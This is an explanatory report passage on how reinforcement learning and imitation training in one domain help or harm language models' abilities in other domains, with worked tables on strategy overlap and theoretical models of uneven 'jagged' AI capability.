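Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) report the largest interference in *Can One Domain Help Others?* They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on a number game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9 to 21 percent, while its coding score fell from 67 to 30 percent. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions lost only 2 points in coding after the same training. The first model could probably still code but had picked up habits that spoiled its answers. Li's team found such a problem after training on code. The rigid format of the training data led the model to answer other questions in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

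Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe similar losses. In one tool-use problem, a model had to call an outside program once to get five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model made the call and stopped. After mathematics training, it made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so its answer was marked wrong.

Imitation did more damage than reinforcement learning. When the team trained both models to copy 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma became worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on ten. Both scored zero on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements. Guessing would get roughly half of these right, so the zeros suggest that the models failed to give usable answers.

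These losses are tradeoffs for anyone using the model, but they don't show that two abilities compete for its limited capacity, because another sentence of instruction or a little more training might restore most of what was lost.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues have a theory of why the same training helps a model on one task and harms it on another. In their theory, a model has a set of strategies and picks each with some probability. Reinforcement learning removes the strategies that fail on the training problems and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Suppose a model uses strategies A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and only A and B work in mathematics. After training on mathematics, it uses A 57 percent of the time and B 43 percent, and no longer uses C or D.

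| Strategies that work on the other task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 43% |
| B and C | 50% | 43% |
| C and D | 30% | 0% |

Here success depends only on picking a strategy that works. Whether training on one task helps with another depends on how much their strategies overlap, as in the sampling explanation, and on how often the model used those strategies before training. The second condition could explain why Qwen and Gemma diverged.

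The theory also fits a change in the Qwen model's strategies. Across 240 questions with 16 attempts each, it used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts. Training may have taught it new strategies, or the original model may have used them too rarely for them to show up.

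### Two theories of uneven growth

Two theoretical models ask whether more training should even out a model's abilities. Neither has been fitted to data from real systems.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all tasks along a line. The AI knows the right answer at certain points scattered at random and estimates the answers between them, so its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. Scaling adds more of these points. Gans proves that this never increases the expected error on any task, but that the gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average length.

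He compares the AI to a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but someone crossing still spends 80 percent of the walk on the long ones. The long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, but the difference has fallen from 6 metres to 3. The AI's abilities have therefore stayed equally uneven if we compare their ratios, but moved closer together if we compare their differences.

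The model assumes that a new point never displaces an old one, which rules out tradeoffs, and that the points are spread evenly on average. Gans notes that real coverage is patchy, which would leave some regions, apparently including Amharic, hard even for a very large model.

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many new ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, stopping when an idea repeated an earlier one or made no sense. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think before answering raised its average from about 18 ideas per question to between 31 and 35. The number of ideas also varied more from question to question in stronger models, from a handful to a great many.

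Part of that variation comes from the scoring. If a model had the same small chance of failing at each new idea on every question, the SD of its count would be about as large as its average. A model that averaged 33 ideas would have an SD of about 33, even if every question were equally hard for it. So the wider spread is only weak evidence that abilities become more uneven.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) treats training as a fixed budget of changes to a network. The coupling between two abilities, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much a change that improves one also improves the other. The next table applies the paper's formula to two abilities and a budget of 10 units.

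| Coupling | All training on the first ability | Training split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 10 each |
| 0.5 | 10 and 5 | 7.5 each |
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 5 each |
| −0.3 | 10 and −3 | 3.5 each |

When the coupling is 0, training one ability doesn't help the other, so the two compete for the training budget, but when the coupling is 1, it doesn't matter how the developer divides the training between them.

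Despite its name, this coupling is closer to overlap than to the way abilities strengthen each other in the mutualism model. If each ability depended equally on every connection in its own set within the network, the coupling would be *s*/√(*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>), which is also the formula for the correlation between two tests in Thomson's model.

The theorem behind Shu and Wei's tradeoff shows only that concentrating the budget on one ability lowers the minimum gain guaranteed to the others. Their actual gains might not fall. The theorem also assumes that no training step harms any of the abilities, so under the tradeoff the others could improve less but not get worse. Shu and Wei's prediction that a neglected ability needs its own training still fits the results for logic puzzles and tables.

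### Which mechanism does the evidence support?

Computing power comes closest to a common cause, because making a model larger usually raises its abilities together. But it raises them unequally, and it does little for an ability that the training data barely cover. The quantization model can explain both the shared rise and the unevenness with many separate skills and pieces of knowledge and no general ability, so these results don't establish Epoch AI's deep world.

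Gains seem to carry over from one skill to another mostly because the skills overlap. Mathematics and code, which both benefit from careful step-by-step work, improve each other more often than either improves law or medicine. Mutualism, in which abilities strengthen each other, is the least supported mechanism. In the running example, raising one capacity gave the other abilities about a quarter of the gain. One mathematics model in Hu and Zhu's study did slightly better, gaining 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, but on average the 18 models got worse elsewhere. None of the experiments tested whether gains in one skill speed up later learning in another, which then improves the first, as compounding growth would require.

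Real systems seem to lie between the two worlds, and closer to the contingent one for skills that ordinary text rarely contains.

### Many models and one mind

Gemma's developers trained the models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters each from scratch, rather than enlarging the smaller one to make the larger. Comparing models of different sizes trained this way shows what abilities a larger mind would have after similar training, but not whether an existing mind would keep its profile of abilities as it grew. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who improves AI by training a larger replacement. It is less useful for predicting a system that keeps its identity and goes on learning.

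Reinforcement learning and extra thinking time change one existing model, so their effects are better evidence about a single mind than any leaderboard. This evidence is limited because most of the models in the training experiments had no more than 35 billion parameters, and the training was short.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted two curves to their models' scores as the computing power used for training increased. One curve rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles, and the other levels off. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting, but nearly doubling the computing power helped tell them apart. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the rising curve, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.
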